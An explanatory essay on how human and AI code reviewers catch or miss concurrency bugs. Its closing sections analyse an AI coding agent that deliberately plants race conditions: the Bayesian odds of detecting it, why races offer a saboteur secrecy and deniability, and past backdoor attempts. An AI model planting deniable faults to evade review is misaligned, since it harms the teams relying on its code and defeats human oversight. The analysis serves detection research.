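Paul and colleagues had to put each defect in one category from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of the ways software can be insecure. The entry for race conditions, MITRE's *CWE-362*, says that a race can lead to a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The researchers found the defects that reviewers caught by searching for the word "race" and other terms in review comments, which often name the cause. They found the missed defects through bug reports, which may describe only a crash. For 124 of the 374 misses, they took the category from the US government's vulnerability database instead of assigning it themselves.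 The same fault could therefore have been counted as a race if a reviewer caught it and as a use-after-free if nobody did.

Bai, Lawall and colleagues (2019), in *Effective Static Analysis of Concurrency Use-After-Free Bugs in Linux Device Drivers*, found that 42 percent of the use-after-free fixes they examined in Linux drivers involved concurrency. If the same share held for the 65 use-after-free cases in Chromium OS, about 26 of the bugs reviewers missed and one they caught would count as races. The share of races caught would then fall from 88 to about 67 percent. Drivers have an unusual amount of concurrency, so 42 percent may be too high for the rest of an operating system. The calculation only shows how much the result depends on how the bugs were labelled.

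The two synchronization categories also overlap. In the current version of MITRE's catalog, a race condition is a type of improper synchronization, so it makes sense to add the first two rows, which gives 182 catches and 23 misses.

Those 23 include only faults that somebody later found. The reviews in the study run to March 2019, and concurrency bugs often take years to surface, so some races that reviewers approved in the last few years of that period were probably still undiscovered when Paul and colleagues searched the tracker. If only one in five of the missed synchronization faults had been found, the true number missed would be 115 instead of 23, and the share caught would be 61 percent instead of 89. I know of no way to tell whether one in five is realistic.

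Bai and colleagues provide some evidence that reviewers miss many concurrency bugs. Their static analysis tool found 640 use-after-free bugs involving concurrency in the drivers of a single Linux release, all of which the researchers judged to be real. They reported a random 130 of these, and kernel developers confirmed 95. Maintainers normally review driver code before it enters the kernel, so reviewers had missed a substantial number of bugs. The miss rate is unknown because nobody counted how many similar bugs the maintainers had stopped.

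Finally, Paul and colleagues looked only at security defects, so a race that makes a bank lose a deposit but gives an attacker no access might appear in neither group.

### When reviewers miss things

Paul and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find which features of a review predicted whether reviewers caught a defect. The strongest predictor was the number of directories a change touched, and the odds of catching a defect fell as that number rose. This fits the idea that reviewers do worse when they need more context. But the model did not include the type of defect, so it can't show whether changes that touch many directories are harder to review or just tend to contain harder defects.

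The odds that reviewers caught a defect were about four and a half times as high if the change was a bug fix, perhaps because people read fixes more suspiciously. The odds were also higher if the reviewer had often reviewed the same file before, and if the review took longer. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall did slightly worse. This surprised Paul and colleagues, who suggest fatigue or haste may explain it. Knowing the code seems to have mattered more than general reviewing experience.

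Paul and colleagues describe a study of the Chromium browser by Munaiah and others, which found that reviews with less inquisitive discussion were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Yu and colleagues mention an experiment by Braz and others in which telling reviewers to focus on security made them much more likely to find a defect, while also giving them a checklist didn't help further. It seems reasonable to expect the same for concurrency bugs, but neither summary includes a test of that.

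*Empirical analysis of security related code reviews in npm packages* gives a different reason why reviewers find races. It examined 171 proposed changes to JavaScript packages from the npm registry in which someone had raised a security issue. It concluded that review is effective at identifying race conditions and access control problems because dealing with them requires deep knowledge of the project. In Chromium OS, the need for wide knowledge was the proposed reason that reviewers failed, and access control was one of their worst categories.

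Both accounts can be right. Many npm packages are small enough for one maintainer to know thoroughly, while Chromium OS has more than 41 million lines of code. JavaScript programs also mostly run on a single thread, so their races tend to be between operations that wait for a file or a network reply. These operations can interleave in fewer places, and those places are easier to see. But the npm study started from issues that people had raised, so it can show that reviewers sometimes find races but not that they usually do.

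### An experiment on reading concurrent code

An experiment could avoid most of these problems, because the researchers would know which faults were in the code. *A Comparative Study of the Usability of Two Object-oriented Concurrent Programming Languages* (Nanz, Torshizi and colleagues, 2010) describes one of the few experiments to cover concurrent code. In it, 67 undergraduates at ETH Zurich took a written test in which they had to interpret, debug and write concurrent programs. Thirty-seven of them, chosen at random, used Java threads. The other 30 used SCOOP, a system that automatically locks the objects a routine needs before the routine starts, and rules out data races on those objects.

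The students had up to 90 minutes to study the material and two hours for the test. The results favored SCOOP, even though the students had already been trained in Java threads. Some of the difficulty of concurrent code therefore seems to come from the language, and a team may be able to make review easier by choosing a different language. But the experiment compared languages, and students working with pen and paper are a poor guide to how many faults a professional would find in a real code change.

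Nanz and colleagues limited the debugging task to mistakes that a reader could recognize without knowing the program's purpose. For other mistakes, they would have had to explain what each program was supposed to do, and students might have misunderstood the explanation. The bank deposit fault is the kind they left out. A reviewer at work also needs such an explanation to find these faults, but it may not exist, or whoever wrote the change may have written it.

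### From a comment to a fix

Noticing a race in review helps only if someone acts on it. Yu and colleagues tracked the defects in their four projects and found that developers resolved 135 of the 210 races (64 percent) and four of the 11 deadlocks. They counted a defect as resolved even if the developer abandoned the change.

For 97 defects of all types, the review discussion included a reason for leaving the defect unresolved. In 44 of these cases, the developer or the reviewer thought the defect was not worth fixing at that point, sometimes because it would appear only in very unusual circumstances. It is easy to make that argument about races, but it can be badly wrong for code that a busy service runs millions of times a day. In another 33 cases, the developer and the reviewer disagreed, and some developers denied that there was a defect at all.

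Developers fixed 81 percent of the defects for which the reviewer proposed a specific solution, but only 60 percent of those that the reviewer merely pointed out. This may be partly because reviewers can suggest solutions for the easier defects. An attempted fix also does not always remove the bug, since Lu and colleagues found that many first attempts at fixing concurrency bugs were wrong.

It is also harder to convince anyone of a fault that doesn't appear on demand. *Interests, Difficulties, Sentiments, and Tool Usages of Concurrency Developers* (Bagherzadeh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) sorted nearly 157,000 questions about concurrency on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, into 27 topics. Questions about behavior that people could not reproduce were among the hardest to get answered. Questions about race detection tools were most often about tracing a problem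 to its root cause. So even programmers who know that something is wrong often need help understanding it.

### How closely do people review AI-written changes?

The Chromium OS reviews covered changes by human developers, whose habits their colleagues could get to know. Reviewers were slightly more likely to catch a defect the more often they and the author had reviewed each other's work. People may read AI-written changes differently, or not at all.

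*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests, which are proposed changes that await approval, by AI agents and by people in the same projects. About 71 percent of the agents' pull requests had some recorded review, slightly more than for those by people. But much of that review came from other AI systems:

| Who reviewed it | Agent-written, reviewed | Human-written, reviewed |
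|---|---|---|
| AI only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| People and AI | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

Together, these figures mean that a person left a recorded review on about 30 percent of all the agents' pull requests. Some maintainers surely read code without commenting, so people must have looked at a larger share than that. But a comment doesn't always mean that the person inspected the code. About 26 percent of people's review comments on agent-written changes were commands to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes.

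*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34 percent of the projects that received pull requests from agents in May 2025 merged all of them without review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to 13 percent. Projects that skip some reviews seem to choose by how risky a change looks. They skipped review for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests, 41 percent of their refactorings and 25 percent of their bug fixes, compared with 8 to 14 percent of people's changes, depending on the type. Assuming that a refactoring is safe because it is supposed to leave the code's behavior unchanged is risky in concurrent code, where moving a line out of a locked section can introduce a race. A project with a lot of shared data therefore has good reason to review refactorings as carefully as new features.

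Other evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code gets more attention from reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did, but those from all five were merged faster on average. Reviewers could be approving them carelessly, or people could be giving agents simpler and better-defined tasks. None of these studies counted the concurrency bugs that reviewers found or missed, so they describe how much attention AI-written changes get but not how well reviewers find those bugs.

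*Coding With "Enemy"*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that 94 percent of developers failed to detect sabotage by an AI coding agent they were working with, though it did not concern concurrency.

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Forty-five percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said that their organizations already relied on AI agents to review the code those same agents had written. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from the impression that people can't keep up.

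## How well do AI reviewers find concurrency bugs?

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads code and describes the faults it finds. In 2023, the best models were about as accurate as a conventional race detector on very short programs, but they could rarely identify which memory accesses conflicted. By 2026, models had helped to find races in the Linux kernel that people had overlooked for years. AI can therefore catch such bugs, but measuring how often it does would also require counting the ones it misses, and there seems to be no published count for concurrency bugs in everyday code review.

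### Tests on short programs

In *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) gave four models 198 programs from DataRaceBench, a collection that researchers also use to test conventional detectors. About half of the programs contain a data race. Comments in the original files reveal which ones do, so the researchers removed them. They then asked each model for a yes or no on each program and compared the answers with the results of Intel Inspector, a dynamic detector.

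| | Races found | Races missed | False alarms | Clean programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 23 | 28 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66 | 34 | 55 | 43 |
| Llama 2 (small version) | 65 | 35 | 57 | 41 |
| StarChat-beta | 63 | 37 | 68 | 30 |
| Intel Inspector | 88 | 11 | 44 | 53 |

GPT-4 was right about 74 percent of the programs and Inspector about 72 percent. Inspector found more of the races, and GPT-4 raised fewer false alarms. The other three models did slightly better or slightly worse than a coin flip. The paper ranks them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.60, lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

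A developer also needs to know which accesses conflict. When GPT-4 had to identify the variables involved, it succeeded for only 14 of the 100 racy programs, and its F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.19. *Deep Learning Based Concurrency Bug Detection and Localization* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a smaller model trained specifically on concurrency bugs. The model scored 0.86 at telling whether code contained a bug, but the code it marked as faulty and the code that was actually faulty overlapped by only 15 percent of their combined extent.

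These models are long out of date. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, a paper from November 2026, cites a study by Jain and Purandare in which leading models reliably detected data races and deadlocks in small programs. DataRaceBench has become less useful as a test because it is public and its answers may be in newer models' training data, as *Mizzle* warns. *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code* (2026) still uses it to test models that learn to predict ThreadSanitizer's verdict without running the program. Such a model could require far fewer resources than the detector, but it may also learn the detector's mistakes, which were frequent on these programs.

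A small program fits in a model's context, so the model can see everything relevant at once. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent working in a repository of about 406,000 lines, where it had to choose what to read. The interleaving that had caused the failure was recorded only in the state of the running system. The agent's wrong explanations were consistent with the evidence it had seen, so it needed better access to evidence more than better reasoning.

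*Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026) supports the same conclusion for programs whose processes exchange messages instead of sharing memory. AI did about as well overall as MUST, a conventional tool that checks such programs while they run. AI was slightly better at spotting an invalid value in a call, which a reader can often see in one place, and worse at spotting calls in the wrong order.

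### One hundred runs of o3

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on a use-after-free he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes his audit of ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. The bug was in the ksmbd code that logs users in.

A person would have to read about 3,300 lines of code to understand that bug. Heelan gave o3 those lines and a short description of ksmbd, told it to look for use-after-free bugs, and urged it to report no bugs rather than false ones. The model had no tools, so it could only read the code. Heelan ran the same request 100 times, and later repeated the experiment with about 12,000 lines, which covered all of ksmbd's commands instead of one.

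| Model | Lines of code | Runs that found the known bug |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 of 100 |

With the shorter code, o3 reported no bug in 66 runs, and another 28 reports were false. (These counts add up to 102, which Heelan doesn't explain.)

Repeating a review raises the chance of finding a bug, just as repeating a test does. The runs are independent because the model samples a new answer each time. If each run has an 8 percent chance of finding the bug, 36 runs give a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once. At 1 percent, it takes 299 runs. But 36 runs would also produce about ten false reports alongside three correct ones, and someone would have to tell them apart.

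The known bug, as Heelan first describes it, doesn't need two threads, so the 8 percent is not a detection rate for concurrency bugs. While reading the model's output on the longer code, Heelan happened to notice a report of a previously unknown concurrency bug, now listed as CVE-2025-37899. When a user logged off on one connection, ksmbd released the user's record, even though a thread serving a second connection to the same session might still be using it. To spot this, a reviewer has to know that two connections can share a session and that nothing makes one wait for the other.

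Heelan doesn't say how many of the 100 runs reported the new bug, but puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. Heelan also realized from the report that the fix proposed earlier for the known bug was incomplete, because it ignored the second connection. Some of o3's reports on the known bug had made the same mistake, and others had avoided it.

### Two old races in the Linux kernel

The models of 2026 found harder bugs, with more help from people and tools. *RefluXFS*, published by the security company Qualys in July 2026, reports a race condition in XFS, a file system that several major versions of Linux use by default. The race had been in the kernel since 2017. Qualys researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for a race similar to Dirty COW, a well-known kernel bug from 2016. Over several rounds, they refined their instructions and narrowed the search to the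 directories for memory management and file systems, and the model found this race. The researchers then checked its reasoning, reproduced the fault and verified each technical claim themselves.

In the other case, Claude Opus 4.6 directed a fuzzer rather than only reading the code. A fuzzer feeds a huge number of semi-random inputs to other software and watches for crashes. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used this method in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* to find a race in the kernel's bonding driver, which combines several network connections into one. The race had been there from January 2022 to March 2026, despite continuous fuzzing and several rounds of code review.

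Bajaj and colleagues explain why fuzzers had missed this race. Most fuzzers concentrate on inputs that reach new code. The race was between code that sends data and code that changes the settings. A fuzzer could easily reach each separately, so it had no signal to prioritize the combination until the failure occurred. The agent recognized that the two were related and had the fuzzer spend more time on them. Human reviewers could have made the same connection, but few people are experts in concurrency, and the kernel has more than 30 million lines of code.

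Both races lasted longer than the average kernel concurrency bug, which takes almost three and a half years to find. Better models could therefore still find a fault later if it gets past review, including by searching for one particular kind of mistake.

But these are selected successes. Qualys doesn't report how many false leads the model produced or how many other races it missed in the same directories. Bajaj and colleagues mention about 200 distinct kernel crashes and more than 20 bugs with CVE numbers, but don't say how many were races. Neither case gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many races there were to find. Both organizations also had reasons to publish a success. Qualys, for example, sells security software and did the work in partnership with Anthropic.

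The searches also differed from ordinary review. The people running them could choose which kind of bug to look for and which part of the kernel to search, and could try again if they found nothing. An ordinary reviewer has to check each new change for every kind of fault, usually within hours, and can't spend days on a change that is probably fine.

### Why confirmation is harder than suspicion

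An AI reviewer can suspect a race after reading a few functions. Confirming it by experiment requires making the threads run in the order that triggers it, on a system with the right settings and hardware.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) measured how much harder this is for races. An AI agent received the patch for each of 100 kernel vulnerabilities that researchers had already shown to be real, and had to make the unpatched kernel fail.

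| Model and setting | Races reproduced | Other vulnerabilities reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, extra-high reasoning | 7 of 24 (29.2%) | 49 of 76 (64.5%) |

With only 24 races, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large in both settings. In the stronger setting, the agent reproduced 56 of the 100 vulnerabilities in its first run and 63 in at least one of two runs. Further attempts at the rest reproduced only one more. The agent also had help that a reviewer lacks, because the patch showed it where the fault was and how the developers had fixed it.

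A failed attempt to reproduce a race is therefore weak evidence that the race isn't real. Suppose that half of an AI reviewer's reports are correct, and that an agent can reproduce real bugs at the higher of the two rates. If the agent fails to reproduce a reported race, the probability that the race is real drops only from 50 to 41 percent. For other kinds of bugs, it drops to 26 percent. A maintainer who dismissed every race report that lacked a working demonstration would dismiss most of the correct ones.

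Even a crash may leave the cause unclear. When the fuzzer finally triggered the bonding race, the crash report showed a use-after-free but not the race behind it, and the failure did not repeat reliably. The agent guessed that a race was responsible and wrote a program to test this. Many versions failed, and the agent took several hours to get one that worked.

A machine-checked proof doesn't depend on timing, because it only has to show that some order of steps leads to the fault. In *Mizzle*, Claude Opus 5.5 had to prove that each of 34 short programs contained a data race. It succeeded in all three attempts at every program, at an average cost of 43 cents. ThreadSanitizer, run 100 times on each program, reported a race in 31 of them. But the model was told in advance that every program had a bug, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find races or how often it would flag correct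 code.

The researchers also ran an agent on Saturn, a library of data structures that several threads can share. It found and proved two previously unknown bugs. One caused an incorrect count of stored items, and appeared about once in 20,000 runs of a script the agent had written to trigger it. At that rate, a tester would need about 60,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the bug. A developer who stopped after a few thousand runs without seeing the bug would reasonably have called it a false alarm.

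### Routine review of new changes

The best-documented case of routine AI review is Sashiko, a Google-maintained system that reads proposed Linux kernel patches and emails comments to the kernel developers. Sashiko's developers tested it on the bugs fixed by the kernel's 1,000 most recent bug-fixing commits. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6 percent of them. Sashiko's developers say this is in some sense already better than people, since human reviewers had let all of these bugs through.

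That comparison is unfair to the human reviewers. The test contains only bugs that people missed, so people would score zero on it however good they were. It leaves out the bugs they caught, many of which Sashiko might have missed.

*MCR-Bench*, a collection of 2,269 review tasks, has the opposite bias. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built it from defects that human reviewers had raised, and excluded changes later found to have introduced a bug. The models they tested did poorly overall, and were much more likely to miss defects that were inconspicuous or depended on the meaning of the code. Many races fit that description, but the paper's main findings don't cover races separately. A fair comparison between people and AI would need both the bugs that people catch and the ones they miss.

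Sashiko's 53.6 percent also tells us little about how well it finds concurrency bugs. If a tenth to a fifth of kernel bug fixes concern concurrency, as the earlier estimates suggest, the test included perhaps 100 to 200 such bugs. Sashiko could have missed all of them and still reached 53.6 percent by finding about 60 to 67 percent of the others. It almost certainly found some, but the overall rate doesn't show how many. If the results were sorted by bug type, the sample would be large enough to give a useful rate for concurrency bugs.

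### How many warnings are wrong?

Estimates of Sashiko's false alarms vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures how maintainers responded to Sashiko's emails and cites an evaluation of 48 review discussions. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel maintainer, gave another figure in a debate summarized in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026).

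| Who | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko's developers | False alarms, from limited manual checks | "well within 20% range" |
| Evaluation cited by Wu and colleagues | Incorrect reviews | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Morton | Reviews that identified an actual bug | about 60% |
| Wu and colleagues | Emails whose bug a maintainer confirmed | 9.3% |

Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, objected that Morton's figure is for whole reviews, which often contain several comments. The share of individual comments that are correct could be much lower. The 204 reviews that bexelbie analyzed contained 466 findings, or 2.3 per review. If 60 percent of those reviews identified exactly one real bug and all the other findings were wrong, only 26 percent of the findings would be correct.

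The 9.3 percent is low mainly because maintainers answered only 21.2 percent of the emails. They confirmed a bug in a little under half of those they answered. The bug reports in the unanswered emails may have been wrong, or the maintainers may not have had time to check them.

Wu and colleagues tried to settle such cases by building a system that turns a review into a program that demonstrates the bug. It succeeded for 49 of 100 recent Sashiko reviews, taking a little over an hour and costing 21 cents per review on average. The researchers sent the demonstrations to the maintainers, who replied to 35 and confirmed 34. Wu and colleagues present this as a rise in the confirmation rate from 9.3 to 69.4 percent, but the 69.4 percent leaves out the 51 reviews that their system could not reproduce. The maintainers confirmed 34 percent of the full 100, which is still a large improvement over 9.3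 percent.

The other 51 reviews may still have been right. Many described faults that appear only on unusual systems, and races required a virtual machine with several processor cores. Wu and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for races. Judging by Pu and colleagues' results, correct reports of races are probably overrepresented among the failures.

In the analysis by bexelbie, who works on Linux at Microsoft, about 12 percent of Sashiko's findings concerned how a patch interacts with existing code. That figure only roughly indicates how often Sashiko comments on concurrency, because the category includes ordinary function calls as well as locks and simultaneous access, and some races probably fell into other categories. Comments in this category were the longest, averaging 103 words, because they had to explain the existing code as well as the change. Bexelbie did not check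 whether the findings were correct.

False alarms matter more in routine review than in a targeted search because most changes are harmless. Suppose 3 in 100 changes introduce a concurrency bug, and an AI reviewer catches half of those bugs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other changes. In 1,000 changes, it would raise 15 correct warnings and about 49 false ones, so about three in four warnings would be wrong. With the same detection and false alarm rates, about nine in ten warnings would be correct on a benchmark like DataRaceBench, where half of the programs have a race.

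Asking a model specifically about concurrency may make this worse. *Identifying Concurrency Bug Reports via Linguistic Patterns* (2026) notes that language models asked to look for concurrency tend to find it where the evidence doesn't support it. That observation is about written bug reports, but the same could happen with code.

Repeating an AI review finds more bugs, but it also produces more false alarms. According to its documentation, Sashiko may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next, even with the same input. Developers at storaged (2026), a project that maintains storage software for Linux, found that a single AI review was not enough because the model seemed to stop after reporting a certain number of issues. When they fixed those and ran it again, it reported new ones. The last run found almost no real issues, and false alarms and trivial complaints seemed to outnumber the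 new discoveries. Their account isn't specific to concurrency.

*ConcurBugBench* (2026), a benchmark in preparation at Columbia University's DAPLab, may fill part of the gap. It will contain nearly 200 real concurrency bugs from programs in Go, Rust, C and C++, and will score AI agents separately on finding, reproducing and repairing them. Each bug needs its own check because concurrency bugs have no common symptom, such as a crash. As of July 2026, DAPLab was still testing those checks and had published no results. The planned collection consists of buggy programs, so unless DAPLab adds correct ones, the benchmark won't measure how often reviewers report bugs in correct code.

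## Can a planted race be told apart from an honest mistake?

Reviewers can rarely tell from a race alone whether an AI agent planted it in its code. It is more useful to estimate how much more often such a race would appear if the agent were sabotaging its work than if it were honest. Bayes' rule uses that ratio to update the probability of sabotage.

### What one race is worth

The rule needs three inputs. All three numbers here are invented, because nobody has measured them for real code:

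- One change in 1,000 is sabotage. This is the prior, the probability before anyone has looked at the code.
- A sabotaged change contains a race 50 percent of the time.
- An honest change contains a race 5 percent of the time, by accident.

Out of 100,000 changes, 100 are sabotage, and 50 of those contain a race. The other 99,900 are honest, and 4,995 of them contain a race. So 50 of the 5,045 races are in sabotaged changes, or about 1 percent. As a formula:

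P(sabotage | race) = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0099

Finding the race makes sabotage about ten times as likely as before, but an accusation against the agent based on this evidence would still be wrong 99 times in 100.

If models improve and the accident rate falls to 0.5 percent, the honest changes will contain only about 500 races. The sabotaged changes will still contain 50, so the probability that a given race was planted rises to about 9 percent. An honest mistake is a less plausible explanation when the author seldom makes that mistake. Investigators will also have fewer races to look into, about 550 instead of 5,045.

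The result depends just as much on the prior:

| Share of changes that are sabotage | Probability of sabotage after one race (5% accident rate) | Probability of sabotage after one race (0.5% accident rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

There is little evidence about which row is realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. That is reassuring, but by the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 tests with no sabotage to show that the sabotage rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the tests would have to resemble the agent's real work.

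The accident rate is also uncertain. It has to be the rate for the same kind of code, so the 7 to 10 percent that Huang and colleagues found on textbook problems can't be used here. A race becomes stronger evidence of sabotage only if honest races become rarer relative to planted ones. If a team starts using a detector that removes nine in ten races of both kinds, fewer races get through, but the ones that do are no more suspicious than before.

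### What a pattern is worth

An agent that makes hundreds of changes leaves more evidence than a single bug does, and we can use that evidence by applying the same rule to the agent instead of the change. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is a saboteur, and that it sabotages one change in ten and does the rest honestly. With a 5 percent accident rate, half of its sabotaged changes and 5 percent of its honest ones contain a race, which is 9.5 percent of all its changes.

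Let h be the share of an honest agent's changes that contain a race, and s the share for a saboteur. If r out of N changes turn out to contain one, the odds of sabotage are multiplied by

(s/h)^r × ((1 − s)/(1 − h))^(N − r)

Each race raises the odds, and each clean change lowers them slightly. With h at 5 percent and s at 9.5 percent, a race multiplies the odds by 1.9 and a clean change by about 0.95. This is what happens over 200 changes:

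| Accident rate | Races expected from an honest agent | Races expected from a saboteur | Probability of sabotage if the saboteur's number turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 19 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 11 | over 99.9% |

At the higher accident rate, 19 races in 200 changes are still weak evidence of sabotage, because an honest agent occasionally produces that many by chance. Being sure would require a longer record. If 95 of 1,000 changes contained a race, the probability of sabotage would be over 99.9 percent even at that rate.

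These figures assume that honest mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro tended to fail repeatedly on the same problems. An honest agent that has misunderstood one lock could easily make the same mistake in 11 places, and an agent assigned to device drivers will produce more races than one that writes web forms. So an unusually high number of races shows that something is wrong with the agent's work, but "over 99.9 percent" greatly overstates how sure we can be of the reason. Giving the same tasks to a different model would help show whether the code was simply hard to write.

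Knowing who gains from the faults would also help. Accidental races should be most common where concurrency is hardest. If an agent's races instead keep appearing where a failure would serve a particular aim, a shared misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation.

### Would a race be any use to a saboteur?

The prior should also depend on whether a race is a sensible choice for a saboteur. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) gives ten criteria for comparing weaknesses in encryption software, each scored so that higher is better for the saboteur.

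| Group | Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Undetectability | How hard the weakness is to discover |
| Secrecy | Lack of conspiracy | How few people and resources it takes to plant the weakness and keep it secret |
| Secrecy | Plausible deniability | How well the weakness could pass for a mistake once someone finds it |
| Utility | Ease of use | How little effort an attack takes |
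| Utility | Severity | How directly the weakness achieves the attacker's goal |
| Utility | Durability | How hard the weakness is to remove after defenders learn of it |
| Utility | Monitorability | How well the saboteur can tell when someone exploits it |
| Scope | Scale | How many potential victims there are |
| Scope | Precision | How narrowly the saboteur can choose whose systems to weaken |
| Scope | Control | How far the saboteur can limit who is able to exploit it |

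One example from Schneier and colleagues shows that a flaw can do well on one of their criteria and badly on another. In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed some lines from the encryption library OpenSSL because debugging tools had flagged them as probable bugs. This made the library's secret keys easy to guess, and nobody noticed until 2008. Schneier and colleagues think it was probably an accident, and call the maintainer a "saboteur" only to describe a role in events. If it had been planned, they write, it would have been very deniable, because an honest engineer without training in cryptography could have done the same. But a saboteur would have had no control over who exploited the flaw, since anyone who learned of it could do so.

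The other example is Dual EC, a random number generator approved by the US standards agency NIST. Whoever chose its constants, allegedly the National Security Agency, could predict its output, while an outsider would have had to solve a very hard mathematical problem first. This much control makes an accident hard to believe, because honest mistakes seldom produce a weakness that only one party can use.

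A race looks more like the Debian flaw. It can do well on all three measures of secrecy: ordinary tests are likely to miss it, one author is enough to introduce it, and honest programmers make the same mistake constantly. (Schneier and colleagues suggest judging secrecy by how long a weakness went unnoticed. The Debian flaw lasted 20 months, and the average accidental concurrency bug in the Linux kernel lasts more than twice as long.)

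But the uncertainty that hides a race from tests also makes its effect unreliable. The scheduler and machine load determine when the fault appears and which users it hits, so ease of use, precision and control all suffer. The likely damage is also hard to judge, as Schneier and colleagues point out about a key generator that only occasionally produces weak keys. A race may never cause the intended harm, or it may cause failures so often in busy code that engineers soon investigate.

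A race is a poor tool for causing a specific event at a specific time, but an agent that only wanted to make a product less reliable wouldn't need that precision or control. The damage would be much like the damage from ordinary bugs, which software teams already have reason to look for. Both considerations should lower our estimate of how much sabotage takes this form, though they don't rule it out. Schneier and colleagues were writing about encryption and deliberately left other kinds of sabotage aside, so their criteria are only a rough guide here.

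### The record of changes: Linux in 2003

In the known cases of deliberately bad code, the evidence of intent has mostly come from outside the code. In November 2003, someone tried to insert a backdoor, a hidden way of taking control of a computer, into the source code of the Linux kernel. The developers kept the master copy in a system called BitKeeper and a duplicate in another called CVS. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* reports that each change to the master copy carried a pointer to the record of its approval.

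BitMover, the company behind BitKeeper, automatically compared the two copies. On November 5, Larry McVoy of BitMover told the other developers in *BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003) that the comparison had flagged a file in the duplicate. The file's three newest entries had no pointer to an approved change and were under the name of a well-known developer, who denied making them. McVoy had already repaired the file and wrote that it was "not a big deal".

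Another developer asked, out of curiosity, which lines had changed. McVoy had seen the lines without noticing a backdoor, but after he posted them, two readers recognized one within half an hour. The lines looked like a routine error check, and the harmful part matched a common programming mistake.

If those two lines had arrived through the normal process, their author could have called them a typing error. That excuse was hard to believe because someone had apparently broken into a server to add them. A Princeton CITP post says it was undoubtedly an attempted backdoor, although nobody ever identified the culprit. The same post mentions the Debian flaw, which a colleague of the writer had concluded was probably not a backdoor. The history of that change suggested an honest mistake, because the maintainer had an ordinary reason for making it.

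This kind of evidence would be less helpful against a coding agent. The 2003 change stood out because it had bypassed approval. An agent normally submits its work openly, under its own account and in response to a request, so a planted race would leave the same records as any other change.

### A wrong accusation: Minnesota in 2021

Linux developers have also seen malice where there was none. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent them four patches under false names to test whether reviewers would notice deliberate flaws. According to the *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, the developers rejected three and accepted the fourth, which turned out to be correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break.

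Reviewers could see that the three patches were wrong, but not that they were wrong on purpose. One maintainer took the sender for a beginner and patiently explained how to make the change properly. The purpose of the patches became public only when the researchers released a paper about them that November.

In April 2021, after seven months of silence, University of Minnesota developers sent a few more poor patches, and many people assumed the experiment had resumed. Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the other maintainers to stop accepting the university's work and began reviewing all its past contributions. Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, reported on April 21 that the latest patch was "not an honest mistake". A day later, the advisory board said the recent patches appeared to have been sent in good faith, according to a later news report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux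 Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

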